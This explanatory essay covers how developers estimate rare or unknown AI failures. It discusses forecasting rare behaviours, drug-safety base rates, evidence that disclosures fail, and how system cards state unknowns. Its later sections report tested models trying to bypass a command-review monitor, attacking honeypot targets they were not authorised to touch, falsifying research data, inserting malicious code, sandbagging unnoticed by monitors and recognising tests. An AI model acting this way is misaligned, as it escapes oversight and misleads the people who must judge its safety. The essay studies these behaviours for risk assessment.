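Counting kinds of failure works only if testing has found some failures. For the most dangerous behaviour, such as explaining how to make a chemical weapon, a developer hopes to find none. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), by Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, describes a way to learn more from tests that the model passes.

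A language model can answer the same request differently each time. It might refuse a dangerous request 999 times and comply once, so a single refusal is weak evidence that it will always refuse. Jones and colleagues estimate each request's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour on any one try. They then examine how the highest probabilities rise as the number of requests grows.

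Suppose the riskiest of 100 requests works once in 10,000 tries, or 10⁻⁴, and the riskiest of 1,000 works once in 1,000, or 10⁻³. With ten times as many requests, the exponent has gone from −4 to −3, which is three-quarters of its earlier value. Jones and colleagues assume that each further tenfold increase multiplies the exponent by three-quarters again, and the mathematics of extreme values gives some reason to expect this. The exponent would then be −2.25 at 10,000 requests and about −1.69 at 100,000. The riskiest of 100,000 requests would therefore work about once in 49 tries, though the developer has tested only 1,000 requests. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit the pattern to the ten riskiest requests in the test set.

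One study tested a forecasting method on requests for instructions involving 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using several of Anthropic's Claude models. When forecasting the riskiest of 90,000 requests from a sample of 900, the method came within a factor of ten of the true value 86 per cent of the time. Over a wider range of sample sizes, it did so 72 per cent of the time. Its forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that extrapolates from all the requests. A forecast that is too low may lead a developer to release a model it should have held back.

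A forecast that could be off by a factor of ten can still be accurate enough for a decision. If a developer would accept at most one dangerous answer in a billion and the forecast is one in 10,000, the true rate would be too high even after allowing for that error. With a forecast of one in 300 million, the same error could mean that the true rate is acceptable.

Most of these experiments measured how likely the model was to produce one particular sentence or keyword, because a computer can calculate that without generating thousands of answers. Useful instructions can take many forms, so Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller test in which they sampled whole answers and searched them for a keyword. They forecast whether any request would work more than half the time, and were right in 75 per cent of cases. They also had some success forecasting power-seeking and self-preservation, but only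 on multiple-choice questions, and a model that picks a worrying option may not act on it.

Probabilities too small to look alarming for any single request can also add up over many requests. If each of 500,000 requests has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing the dangerous answer, the chance that at least one does so is over 99 per cent.

Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on at most about 1,000 times as many requests as they had sampled. They think the method would extend to the billions of requests that popular models receive, but checking that directly would be extremely expensive. The method also works only for behaviour that someone has already identified. Before April 2025, OpenAI could have used it to forecast how often GPT-4o would flatter users, but only if it had already thought to measure flattery.

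### Judging a new system by the record of earlier ones

The record of earlier products may be a better guide to failures that nobody has identified than any test of the new product. If a third of similar products had a serious hidden fault, a sensible first guess is that the next one has about a one-in-three chance of having one too, even if its own tests look good. Kimmelman and London argue in *Predicting harms and benefits in translational trials* that researchers planning first-in-human trials often base their predictions on too narrow a range of laboratory and animal evidence. They give the example of semagacestat, an Alzheimer's drug. In its trial, patients who took the drug developed dementia earlier and had more skin cancer than those on the placebo.

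First trials in healthy people have a fairly good record. Ezekiel Emanuel and his colleagues examined 394 early trials of non-cancer drugs that Pfizer ran between 2004 and 2011, with 11,028 participations in total. Penn Today reports 34 serious adverse events, a rate of 0.31 per cent, of which 11 were related to the drug and seven to study procedures. None of the volunteers died or suffered lasting disability linked to the drugs, but by the rule of three, the true rate of such harm could still be as high as about one in 3,700. The Royal Statistical Society cites similar, older unpublished figures from a European trade association, which recorded 128 serious events in 65,205 participations between 1991 and 1998, or about one in 500.

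These averages would have been little help to the six men who took TGN1412, all of whom ended up in intensive care. Most new drugs harm almost nobody and a very few harm nearly everyone, which is roughly what Smith believed about his. A volunteer would do better to ask about drugs of the same type, but the closer the match has to be, the fewer drugs there are to count. TGN1412 was the first of its class, and the closest comparison was OKT3, an antibody that had caused cytokine storms.

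Approved drugs have a worse record, though "safety problem" has a broader meaning for drugs. Downing and colleagues (2017) followed 222 drugs that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010. According to their abstract, reprinted in katheride's *Many Drugs Face Safety Issues After FDA Approval*, 71 of them, or 32 per cent, later had at least one new safety problem. The 123 problems consisted of three withdrawals from the market, 61 "boxed" warnings, the FDA's most prominent kind, and 59 other safety announcements. For half of the 71 drugs, the first problem emerged more than 4.2 years after approval.

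The size and length of the trials explain much of this. The Hospitalist reports that most trials supporting approval enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less. If none of 1,000 patients suffers a particular harm, its true rate could still be three in 1,000. A six-month trial cannot detect harm that takes two years to develop, however many patients enrol.

The record also shows which new drugs deserve more suspicion. After adjusting for other factors, Downing and colleagues found that problems were almost four times as frequent for psychiatric drugs. They were about twice as frequent for drugs with accelerated approval, which the FDA can grant on earlier evidence, and for drugs it approved close to its own deadline. A later study, *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, found that 36 of 52 cancer drugs (69 per cent)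 had a safety action after approval. But 33 of the 52 had new entries in the ordinary list of warnings and precautions, which Downing and colleagues did not count. Without those entries, the share would be at most 23 per cent, so the measured rate can triple depending on what counts as a problem.

An AI developer could compile a similar record by counting how many of its past releases had a serious fault that its tests missed. It could add how long each fault took to find and how many people it affected. If seven of its last 20 releases had such a fault, the rate would be 35 per cent, although with so few releases the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 15 to 59 per cent. A user deciding whether to connect her inbox to a new release in its first week would find this record more useful than another score on a programming test.

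Someone would have to keep the record honestly. The FDA issues the warnings that Downing and colleagues counted, whereas an AI developer would be counting its own mistakes. A company that never looked for faults after release would have a perfect record, so outsiders would also need to know how hard it had looked. It is also unclear whether the record of earlier models applies to a new one. The long-running model that OpenAI tried out with its own staff got around restrictions that had stopped earlier models, so their record would have been a poor guide to it. Even so, if a developer expects a new model to do far more than the last one, that is a reason to raise the estimate rather than omit it.

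### When real use differs from the tests

All these calculations assume that the tests, or the earlier products, resemble what comes next. Suppose Ines's developer runs 10,000 tests on office documents without a failure. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 failures in 10,000 jobs. But 2 per cent of real jobs involve photographs, and the agent ruins one in ten of those. Its true failure rate is 0.02 × 0.1, or 20 in 10,000, nearly seven times the upper bound. A billion jobs would produce two million failures instead of at most 300,000.

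A more careful developer would admit that some share *u* of real jobs is unlike anything it has tested, and that the agent might fail at all of those jobs. The upper bound on the failure rate then becomes roughly 3/*n* + *u*. If *u* is 2 per cent, 10,000 tests without a failure give a bound of 2.03 per cent, and ten million give 2.00003 per cent. After enough tests, almost all the remaining uncertainty comes from *u*, which a developer can reduce only by testing different jobs or restricting what the agent may do.

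Developers can estimate *u* by giving the agent to a limited group and sorting a random sample of their requests into kinds. The Good–Turing estimate then gives the likely share of requests whose kind does not appear in the sample. Jones and colleagues likewise suggest drawing test requests from past use or a small public trial. They hope that past requests will represent future ones for many risks, but point out that attackers adapt and people find new uses as models improve. A model that recognises tests may also behave differently in them, even when the requests are the same.

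Sampling would have put photographs into the tests within days, since other customers had them before Ines did. It could not have helped with the new camera format, which splits a picture between two files, because no sample of any size would have contained such a picture before the camera maker introduced the format.

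## Evidence that standard warnings and required disclosures fail to inform

A developer that has estimated how many failures it still has to find can publish that estimate. It can also print a standard warning, like the one Ines read about an agent that "may behave in ways we have not yet seen". Researchers have studied how people respond to standard warnings and required notices in medicine, online shopping and product labelling. Most people skip long notices, and even a short one that people read closely may not change their minds.

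### A test for boilerplate

Boilerplate is standard wording that a developer would use for any product, however risky. If the developer would have written the same sentence about a more dangerous product, reading it should not change anyone's estimate of the danger.

Suppose Ines thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that an agent has a serious hidden fault. If every developer prints the same warning, faulty agent or not, Bayes's rule gives her this estimate after reading it:

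(0.1 × 1) ÷ (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1) = 10 per cent

Now suppose developers print "We have not tested this agent on photographs" for 60 per cent of agents with a serious fault but only 10 per cent of the others. After reading that sentence, her estimate should be:

(0.1 × 0.6) ÷ (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 40 per cent

If she looked for the sentence about photographs and did not find it, she should lower her estimate to about 5 per cent. Boilerplate is always included, so she can never learn anything from its absence.

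The unforeseeable-risk clause in consent forms fails the test if King is right that everybody adds it. Boilerplate can still be useful, as "Do not use in the bath" is good advice about any hairdryer, though it doesn't help a buyer choose between two of them. The calculation also assumes that Ines had already thought about hidden faults. Someone who had never considered them might learn something the first time she read the standard sentence, but not after she had read it many times.

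### Ben-Shahar and Schneider's argument

The best-known criticism of disclosure rules is *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, by the American law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider (2010). The paper examines laws that require one party to give another a standard set of facts before a decision, such as the terms of a loan or the risks of an operation. It argues that these laws rarely work because lawmakers, companies and readers all have to do several difficult things in a row.

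Lawmakers have to choose the right facts to disclose and keep them few, but they have little reason to limit what they require. Disclosure rules cost the government almost nothing, and hardly anyone opposes them. The US Senate passed the Truth in Lending Act, a model for many later rules, by 92 to 0. Ben-Shahar and Schneider found several hundred disclosure rules in the statutes of just three states. One requires schools for traffic offenders to warn applicants that they might meet repeat traffic offenders. Each scandal creates pressure for another rule, and when a rule fails, reformers usually propose to improve it or add to it.

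People then have to read what they receive. Ben-Shahar and Schneider imagine a man, Chris Consumer, who reads every disclosure he meets in one day. He reads the sticker on his toaster, a towing company's terms, two pages on the risks of a flu jab and a pharmacy's privacy notice of 2,023 words. By the time he turns on the football game, it is in its third quarter. He could have read any one of these documents easily enough, but nobody could read this much every day.

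Readers also have to understand and remember the facts. In one study that Ben-Shahar and Schneider cite, women of above-average literacy answered three questions about numbers, such as what 1 per cent of 1,000 is, and 30 per cent got none right. Patients questioned immediately after a long explanation of their treatment commonly answer only a third to a half of simple questions correctly. Plainer words help less than one might hope, because replacing a technical term with an explanation makes the form longer.

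Finally, for disclosure to work, people must use the facts to make better decisions. Expert racing tipsters grew more confident when a psychologist gave them more information about the horses, but they predicted no better with 40 facts than with five. This fits King's worry that a detailed consent form can give false reassurance. Other people simplify the decision by looking at one fact, as borrowers do when they ask only whether they can afford the monthly payment.

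Chris is a caricature, since few people need to read about their toaster. But Ben-Shahar and Schneider also cite evidence from people with much better reason to read, such as those joining drug trials. In one careful study of cancer trials, many volunteers did not realise that the treatment was unproven. Other researchers tried to teach patients how their health plans paid doctors. They mailed the information, then phoned to test the patients and repeat what they had missed. The patients learned a good deal, but most could still answer no more than half of the questions.

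A warning can be worthwhile even if it helps only a small share of users. Suppose half of an agent's users read a warning, half of those understand it, half of those remember it when it matters, and half of those act on it. Then 6.25 per cent would benefit, or 625,000 out of ten million users. Whether this justifies the warning depends on how much it harms everyone else. Ben-Shahar and Schneider think the harms are often larger than they look. Readers have limited attention, so a required warning can crowd out a more useful one. A court may also be less willing to strike down an unfair term if the company can show that it disclosed the term properly.

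In a summary of his book with Schneider, Ben-Shahar (2014) wrote that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good". This goes further than their 2010 paper, in which they denied claiming that no disclosure can ever work and accepted that very simple information sometimes helps.

### How few people open the terms

*Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2014) tracked the browsing of 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two shoppers in every 1,000 opened the licence agreement, and most of those read only a small part of it. Ben-Shahar and Schneider report that in an earlier version of the study, the typical reader spent 29 seconds on a page that averaged more than 2,000 words. Another company hid an offer of $1,000 in its licence for anyone who wrote in to claim it, and nobody did so until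 four months and 3,000 downloads later.

Estimates of the share of people who open terms or privacy policies vary with the setting. A review by the Behavioural Insights Team, which ran experiments on contract terms for the British government, cites figures from under 1 per cent to about 20 per cent.

The one or two shoppers in 1,000 who read the licence seem too few to keep sellers honest. Economists had suggested that a small group of careful buyers might be enough, because sellers would not want to lose them, as an earlier version of the paper by Bakos and colleagues explains. But those who read the licence may not be so careful either. Marotta-Wurgler's *Does Contract Disclosure Matter?* found that people who read a licence were equally likely to buy the software however one-sided its terms were. Displaying the licence more prominently hardly increased the number of readers.

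In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2016) invited 543 people to join NameDrop, a fictitious social network. A "quick join" option let people skip the privacy policy, and 74 per cent took it. The others spent an average of 73 seconds on the policy, which should have taken about half an hour to read. Everyone then saw the terms of service, which should have taken 15 to 17 minutes to read. People spent an average of 51 seconds on them, and 93 per cent agreed. The terms allowed NameDrop to share data with employers and the US National Security Agency, and required users to hand over their first-born child as payment. Ninety-eight per cent of participants missed these clauses.

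Public Citizen's *Study finds 83% of consumers agreed to social network terms of service* reports a later experiment with 500 people aged 50 or over, in which 83 per cent agreed to terms with a planted clause requiring them to give up an organ. Agreeing was not necessarily foolish in either experiment, because no court would enforce such a clause and a person who reads every policy in full ends up living like Chris Consumer.

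These studies are mainly evidence about long contracts. They are a good reason not to put a warning about unknown risks in the terms of service, which perhaps one user in 1,000 would open. They do not show that people would ignore a one-line warning next to the button that connects an agent to their inbox, which they could see without opening a document.

### Short notices that made no difference

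Other experiments tested notices that people could read quickly. Ben-Shahar and Chilton (2016), in *Simplification of Privacy Disclosures*, hired a market research firm to run a survey about risky sexual behaviour. Before the questions, respondents saw either one of six versions of the same privacy policy or, in the control group, a blank screen. The versions differed in how closely they followed recommended practices for clear writing, such as plain titles, concrete examples and readable type.

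The policy was meant to alarm people. University of Chicago Law School's *Bringing Data to the Privacy Debate* reports that the clearest version stated that the researchers would sell the answers, give them to insurance companies and not lock them up. People who read it revealed as much as the others, understood their rights no better and were "very pleased" with the policy. Those who had seen the blank screen were also satisfied. The draft abstract, reprinted in Public Citizen's *Ben-Shahar & Chilton Study Finds Simplifying Privacy Disclosures Doesn’t Help*, adds that short warning labels listing only the most unexpected practices failed too.

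Ben-Shahar had already argued in print that such notices are useless, so he and Chilton circulated their predictions before collecting the data. This addresses the suspicion that they chose the analysis to suit the conclusion. It is less clear how far the result extends beyond surveys. People answering a survey may assume that no respectable firm would do what the notice described, and nobody in the experiment suffered any loss. Someone about to give an agent her bank password might pay more attention to a notice.

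A second experiment from the same conference suggests that inattention is only part of the explanation. Lior Strahilevitz and Matthew Kugler showed 1,441 American users of email and social media short extracts from real privacy policies, covering Facebook's use of facial recognition and Google's automatic analysis of emails. Some people read older wording too vague to describe these practices properly, and others read explicit new wording. Participants appeared to have read the extracts closely, but the wording made no measurable difference. Many thought the practices highly intrusive and also thought they had agreed to them, even after reading only the vague version.

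Strahilevitz's explanation is that lawyers look at the words of a policy, while other people rely on their experience of what companies usually do. This affects consent to unknown risks as well as privacy. If users assume that clicking "agree" permits everything, they may believe they have accepted risks that no developer described to them. A developer could then sincerely report that its users feel they have consented, even though, on Eyal's account, people authorise only what someone has described to them.

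Even a clear and disturbing notice changed nothing here when people had little reason to connect it with a decision. Better wording has helped people in other experiments, so these results do not mean that every short warning is futile.

### Warnings that make matters worse

A disclosure can also make people less cautious. Sivanathan and Kakkar (2017) studied American drug advertisements, which have to mention side effects. In a series of experiments, some people learned only about a drug's serious side effects, such as a stroke, while others also learned about minor ones, such as a dry mouth. Those with the longer list judged the side effects less severe overall and found the drug more attractive. People seem to average the severity of the side effects instead of adding it up, even though an extra side effect can't make a drug safer.

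The dilution experiments concerned known side effects, so applying their results to unknown risks is an extrapolation, though a plausible one. If an agent's release notes warn that it may delete original files, format a table badly, answer slowly or behave unexpectedly, a reader who averages these warnings will worry less about her files than if she had read only the first. She may even take "behave unexpectedly" to mean another minor nuisance.

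Disclosure can also change how the person making it behaves. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) asked people to estimate the value of coins in jars, with help from advisers who could examine the jars more closely. Some advisers earned more when the estimates were too high. Those who had to disclose this gave more exaggerated advice than those who did not, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough to make up for it. Ben-Shahar and Schneider suggest that an adviser may exaggerate to offset the warning, or may feel morally entitled to exaggerate because the other person now knows about the incentive.

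This experiment was about a conflict of interest rather than ignorance, but its explanation does not depend on long forms or an identified risk. So a developer that has called its agent experimental might feel freer to release it early or promote it boldly.

### Cancer warnings in California

California's Proposition 65 requires businesses to warn people whose exposure to certain chemicals could reach harmful levels. The state lists about 900 chemicals that cause cancer, birth defects or reproductive harm. In practice, the warning comes close to failing the test for boilerplate, although it passes in principle because products below the legal level do not need one.

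One reason is that the same yes-or-no warning covers products with vastly different risks, as the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, points out. It cites an estimate that smoking carries more than 10,000 times the risk at which the law requires a warning. The American Chemistry Council, which represents manufacturers, objects that a chemical's presence does not necessarily mean that a product could harm anyone, The Spokesman-Review reports.

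Companies also have a reason to warn when in doubt, because a label costs much less than a settlement. The Los Angeles Times (2020) counted 829 settlements under the law in 2018, worth $35 million in total, or about $42,000 each. No public agency checks how many warnings companies post. The newspaper concluded that a shopper can hardly tell whether to choose a product with the warning or one without, since either may carry a high risk, a low risk or none.

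The law has apparently had more effect on manufacturers. Researchers at the Silent Spring Institute, which studies environmental causes of disease, interviewed people at companies that sell in California. The New Lede's *Postcard from California* (2025) reports that more than three-quarters said the law had prompted them to reformulate products, and more than 80 per cent said they consulted its list when deciding which chemicals to avoid. Jennifer Ohayon, who led the study, said companies are extremely reluctant to put the word "cancer" on a label.

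These are companies' own accounts of their good behaviour, but there is also some physical evidence. Cleghorn, writing in Scientific American, reports that levels of most of the chemicals studied fell in people's bodies after California listed them. The levels fell nationwide, which could mean that companies changed the products they sold everywhere, or that something other than the Californian law was responsible. Data exist for only a tiny fraction of the 900 listed chemicals.

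A disclosure rule can therefore protect people who never read the disclosure. For unknown risks, the rule would have to work differently, because a developer can't remove a fault it hasn't found, but it can run a test it would be embarrassed to admit skipping. If Ines's developer had to print "We have not tested this agent on photographs" beside a picture of a photographer, someone at the company would probably suggest spending an afternoon on the test. A warning that the agent "may behave in unexpected ways" wouldn't cause that embarrassment, because every competitor can print it too.

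### Medical disclaimers in chatbots' answers

Chatbots used to add a disclaimer to many of their answers about health. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) measured how often models released between 2022 and 2025 included one. The researchers used 500 questions based on what patients search for online and 1,500 medical images (mammograms, chest X-rays and photographs of skin). They gave each question and image to each suitable model three times. They counted an answer as having a disclaimer only if the model stated that it was not a medical professional or could not give medical advice, so suggesting a visit to the doctor was not enough.

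For written questions, the share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3 per cent in 2022 to 0.97 per cent in 2025. The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, but the average also fell in each year between. For images, Sharma and colleagues report a fall from 19.6 per cent in 2023 to 1.05 per cent in 2025. The 2025 figure is hard to reconcile with their own breakdown, in which a simple average of the four image models from that year is roughly 10 per cent. One of the four, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, added a disclaimer to 69 per cent of chest X-rays and about a quarter of the other images, but the other three had nearly stopped adding disclaimers.

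A patient who saw one of the old disclaimers had slightly more reason than usual to worry about the image or the answer. Models added disclaimers significantly more often to high-risk images, such as suspicious mammograms or X-rays showing pneumonia. GPT-4 Turbo, for instance, attached one to 34 per cent of all mammograms but to 52 per cent of those in the most suspicious category. Models that interpreted images more accurately also tended to add fewer disclaimers.

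The pattern made much less sense for written questions. GPT-3.5 Turbo put a disclaimer on 81 per cent of its answers about mental health but only 0.3 per cent of those about medicines and drug interactions, where following a wrong answer can poison somebody. A patient who had learned to expect a disclaimer on risky subjects might have taken the lack of one to mean that the answer was safe.

Sharma and colleagues want a disclaimer in every medical answer. By the test for boilerplate, that would be no better than having none, because a reader cannot tell a risky answer from a safe one if both carry the same sentence. But they also want the wording to depend on how serious the question is and how likely the user is to misunderstand. That would pass the test if a model could judge these things reliably, but a model that is confidently wrong would omit the stronger warning when the patient needed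 it.

The study counted disclaimers but did not measure whether they changed users' behavior. Some users may have stopped noticing the disclaimers long before they disappeared. The study also tested the models through a programming interface and not in an app, where a company can display a fixed warning under every conversation.

### Disclosures that changed behaviour

Critics think Ben-Shahar and Schneider generalised too far. *Defending Disclosure*, a review in The Regulatory Review, accuses them of ignoring many situations in which required disclosure seems to work. In *TMI?*, the law professor Ryan Bubb argues that how best to design disclosure is still an open question.

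Restaurant hygiene grades are the usual example of successful disclosure, and Ben-Shahar and Schneider accept it. In 1998, Los Angeles County began giving restaurants a grade card to display in the window. Jin and Leslie (2003) found that customers responded to the grades, restaurants became cleaner and fewer people went to hospital with food poisoning. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) later showed that better data did not support the finding about food poisoning, because a large salmonella outbreak had struck southern California before the grades began. Nearby counties that had not changed their grading saw a similar fall in illness.

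Even so, unlike a standard warning, the grades are based on an inspection of the kitchen, differ from one restaurant to the next, and are visible to customers while they can still go elsewhere. Nutrition labels share some of these features. Makers of low-fat salad dressing advertised its low fat content before any law required them to disclose it, so the mandatory labels mainly gave shoppers new information about the fattiest dressings, whose sales then declined. Ben-Shahar and Schneider reply that tastes may already have been changing, and that people who cut down on one fatty food often eat more of another.

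Grades can also have bad effects. One study that Ben-Shahar and Schneider cite found that hospitals and surgeons became reluctant to treat the sickest patients after American states published report cards on heart surgery. An AI developer might similarly avoid the tests on which its model would do badly, to protect its public grade. An inspector could grade how thoroughly the developer had looked for unknown faults, but not the faults themselves, since no inspector can count them.

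The other defence of disclosure is that most people don't need to read it themselves. Many people learned of Altman's warning about ChatGPT agent from news reports instead of OpenAI's own pages. One specialist can read a long safety report and publish what she finds, which can benefit thousands of people who would never read the report. This is more promising than relying on a few careful shoppers, because they don't share what they learn.

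Research on company filings suggests that such specialists need specific details. Listed companies in the United States have to describe their main risks in their annual reports, and many fill the section with dangers any business faces, such as a recession. Hope, Hu and Lu (2016) measured how specific these sections were by counting names, places, dates and amounts. Share prices reacted more strongly to reports with more specific sections, and analysts were better able to assess the companies' risks. Companies with specific risks to report may have had more news, so the wording may not explain the whole difference. Still, a journalist or analyst can investigate a named supplier or a skipped test, but not a statement that unforeseen events may occur.

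The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates these filings, discourages companies from listing risks that could apply to any business. Since 2020, companies that list them anyway have had to put them at the end of the list, under the heading "General Risk Factors", so that investors can skip them.

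## How model cards and system cards state limits and unknowns

No rule requires AI developers to separate general risks from specific ones when they describe a new model. They may report one failed test alongside a caution that would apply to any model, and readers have to tell the two apart.

### From the model card to the system card

Margaret Mitchell and her colleagues proposed a standard document for machine-learning models in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018). A model card is a one- or two-page record of what a model is for, how developers tested it and how well it did. Mitchell's team wanted the cards to help buyers compare models on fairness as well as accuracy, and to help policymakers know what to ask about a model in a given setting.

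*Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* (2023) lists nine sections in a model card. The first three describe the model, its intended use and the factors that may affect its results. The next three cover the performance measures, the test data and the training data. The last three give the detailed results, the ethical considerations, and any caveats and recommendations. Limits can go in several of these sections. Unsuitable uses belong under intended use. Risks that the developer foresaw, and what it did about them, belong under ethical considerations, according to *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022). Other limits, such as groups of people missing from the test data, go under caveats.

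One of the two sample cards described a program that detects smiles in photographs. The card's caveats included the lack of testing by skin type, which other researchers had already linked to errors. A buyer could learn from this that the test was missing and why it might matter, so even the first model cards had a place for risks that nobody had looked for.

As *A framework for fostering transparency in shared artificial intelligence models* (2021) points out, Mitchell's team recognised that the accuracy of a model card depends on the honesty of its author. The author is usually the model's developer.

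A system card is the longer safety report that a developer publishes with a major release. It covers the safeguards around a model as well as the model itself, which matters because one model can come in several versions. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the two are the same model, but Fable has extra safeguards that stop it from doing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. A test result for one may therefore not hold for the other. The terms "model card" and "system card" still get mixed up. Anthropic had to correct a stray "model card" to "system card" in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6.

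System cards differ greatly in length. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, thezvi, a blogger who reviews these documents in detail, contrasts Anthropic's 150 pages on that model with Google's brief overview of its tests for Gemini 3 Pro. He complains that Google often described a test and in effect added "we are not going to tell you the results", and he found several cases of the same thing in Anthropic's card. Developers sometimes have a good reason to withhold results, since details of a weapons test could help an attacker. In *GPT 5.5*, thezvi also called OpenAI's card for that model "stingy" compared with Anthropic's.

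Even a long system card leaves out much of what a developer knows about risk. Anthropic says its system cards cover "some dimensions of risk", in particular dangerous capabilities, and it publishes a separate risk report every three to six months.

### What audits of the documents can show

*What's documented in AI?* (2024), by Liang and colleagues, examined about 32,000 model cards on Hugging Face. Card writers filled in the section on training most often and the sections on limitations, evaluation and environmental impact least often. An empty limitations section is hard to interpret, because the writer may have looked for limitations and found none, never looked, or found some and left them out.

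Liang and colleagues added detailed cards to 42 popular models that had poor cards or none, and found a moderate increase in downloads. Developers who want more users therefore have some reason to write a card, though not necessarily to describe the model's limits in it.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores the companies behind the largest models on transparency. For the first edition, in October 2023, its team chose 100 indicators, scored ten companies from public information and let them contest the results. For the second, in May 2024, 14 companies submitted their own reports, and some disclosed information they had not published before. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that the average score had since fallen from 58 to 40 out of 100. The team had changed some indicators and added new companies, so the drop doesn't measure exactly how much less transparent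 the original companies became.

These audits can only count what companies publish. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which puts published test results for language models into a common format, has the same limit. It also does not assess whether a score is good enough for a particular use. An auditor working from published documents can notice an empty section but not a result that the company withheld, and she will struggle to notice the absence of a test that nobody thought of.

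### Five ways to state what is not known

When developers write about the limits of their knowledge, they usually do so in one of five ways:

- they tested for something and did not find it
- they tested for it, but the test cannot settle the question
- they did not test for it
- they cannot rule it out, so they treat it as present
- they give a general caution

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, contains all five.

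Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a second model that reviews risky commands and can refuse them. OpenAI tested its models on tasks that began just after a refusal. It reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous flagship, tried to get round the refusal in 5 per cent of runs at its highest reasoning setting, while Astra "made no attempts to bypass the monitor". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 states that the model "shows no new concerning alignment properties". OpenAI's statement is more useful because it names the behaviour and gives an older model's rate for comparison.

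A reader who wants an upper bound also needs the number of runs. OpenAI gives this number for a different test, in which it replayed the last step of 54,218 coding tasks set by its own staff. Its monitor found no misbehaviour of the most severe kind, which forms part of a wider plan. By the rule of three, such misbehaviour should occur in at most about one task in 18,000 if the monitor catches every case. That is doubtful, because when OpenAI told models to do badly on purpose in a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, the first layer of its production monitor caught almost none of this behaviour.

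Other tests cannot settle the question even when the model does well. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test with a honeypot, which is bait that a well-behaved model should leave alone. OpenAI set very difficult hacking challenges and hid a second copy of the answer in nearby software that the model had no permission to attack. Sol made a substantial attack on the bait in 55.4 per cent of runs at its highest setting, and Astra never did. OpenAI adds that this "does not establish that Astra would respect every authorization boundary in real-world settings". The test used only two planted services, in unusually hard challenges.

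Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, reported the same kind of doubt. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But at the highest reasoning setting, about half of Apollo's samples from Astra included a remark that the model was probably in a test, and Apollo had only three days for testing. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour under these conditions were not substantial evidence for or against the model.

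Bad results can be just as hard to interpret. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) put Astra in a simulated hacking exercise where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 samples, Astra went outside the task, for instance by trying to slip malicious code into someone else's software project. But Astra often considered that the project might be fake, and AISI could not yet tell how much this affected Astra's behavior.

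Statements about what nobody tested are usually short and easy to miss. OpenAI says its tests of communication between agents do not measure how often agents working for the same user contact each other, "a behavior we noticed in internal testing". Customers can learn from this that the behaviour exists and that OpenAI had no figure for how often it occurs. AISI reports that it could not complete its tests of how well Astra can be monitored as an agent, and that it "did not directly test if Astra evades monitors successfully". A similar sentence about photographs would have helped Ines.

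OpenAI treats some abilities as present without proof. One of OpenAI's thresholds, High, covers models that could help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat. Astra passed the mark on three of four tests, so OpenAI concluded that it should be "precautionarily treated as High". On one of those three tests, Astra answered 63 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 80 per cent for experts. OpenAI then counted every refusal as correct, because a model trained to refuse may still know the answer, and the score rose to 90 per cent. OpenAI says studies with people in real laboratories may change its conclusion.

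The general caution is that "evaluations represent a lower bound on potential capabilities". This is generally true, but it is boilerplate, since OpenAI printed nearly the same sentence in 2024 about o1, a much weaker model. It also doesn't fit every result in the document. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, and OpenAI thinks the score may be too high. In one task, Astra could not exploit the flaw it had been given, so it recalled a different published flaw and used that. OpenAI then built a second test from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. This account is more useful to a security expert than the general caution. Google's card for Gemini 3 Pro contains even plainer boilerplate, warning that the model may have the general limitations of foundation models, such as hallucinations.

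Anthropic often compares a new model with an earlier one instead of assessing its risk separately. It reports that Claude Opus 5 is not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which it had already judged to pose very low alignment risk. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 used similar reasoning in May 2026, concluding that the model did not advance the frontier. The comparison is reasonable, but if Anthropic missed a risk in Fable 5, it may have missed the same risk in Opus 5.

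The risk verdicts are also hard to interpret. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 states that the model poses "very low alignment risk, though higher than for previous Sonnet models". Without a number, nobody outside the company can tell how much higher the risk could go and still count as very low. In June 2026, Anthropic corrected the summary of its card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 from "low" to "very low" to match a later section. The change probably would not have affected any customer's decisions.

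System cards also change after release. On 9 September, six days after Astra's card came out, OpenAI expanded its account of what the alignment tests could not show, adding that a lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. On 22 September, it corrected Astra's scores on a health test that it had set up wrongly. OpenAI lists these changes at the top of the card, which is good practice, but someone who read the card only on launch day before connecting an agent to her inbox would have missed them.

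### Astra and the Critical threshold

Precautionary classification means treating a model as having a dangerous ability when tests cannot rule it out. A developer that waited for proof of danger might release a dangerous model with ordinary safeguards.

Suppose stronger safeguards cost £20 million and would prevent £1 billion of expected damage if the model has the ability. They are worth the money if the chance that it has the ability exceeds 20 million ÷ 1 billion, or 2 per cent. A developer that says "We are treating this model as High" could then put that chance at 3 per cent or at 97 per cent, because the label describes the safeguards and does not measure how likely the model is to have the ability.

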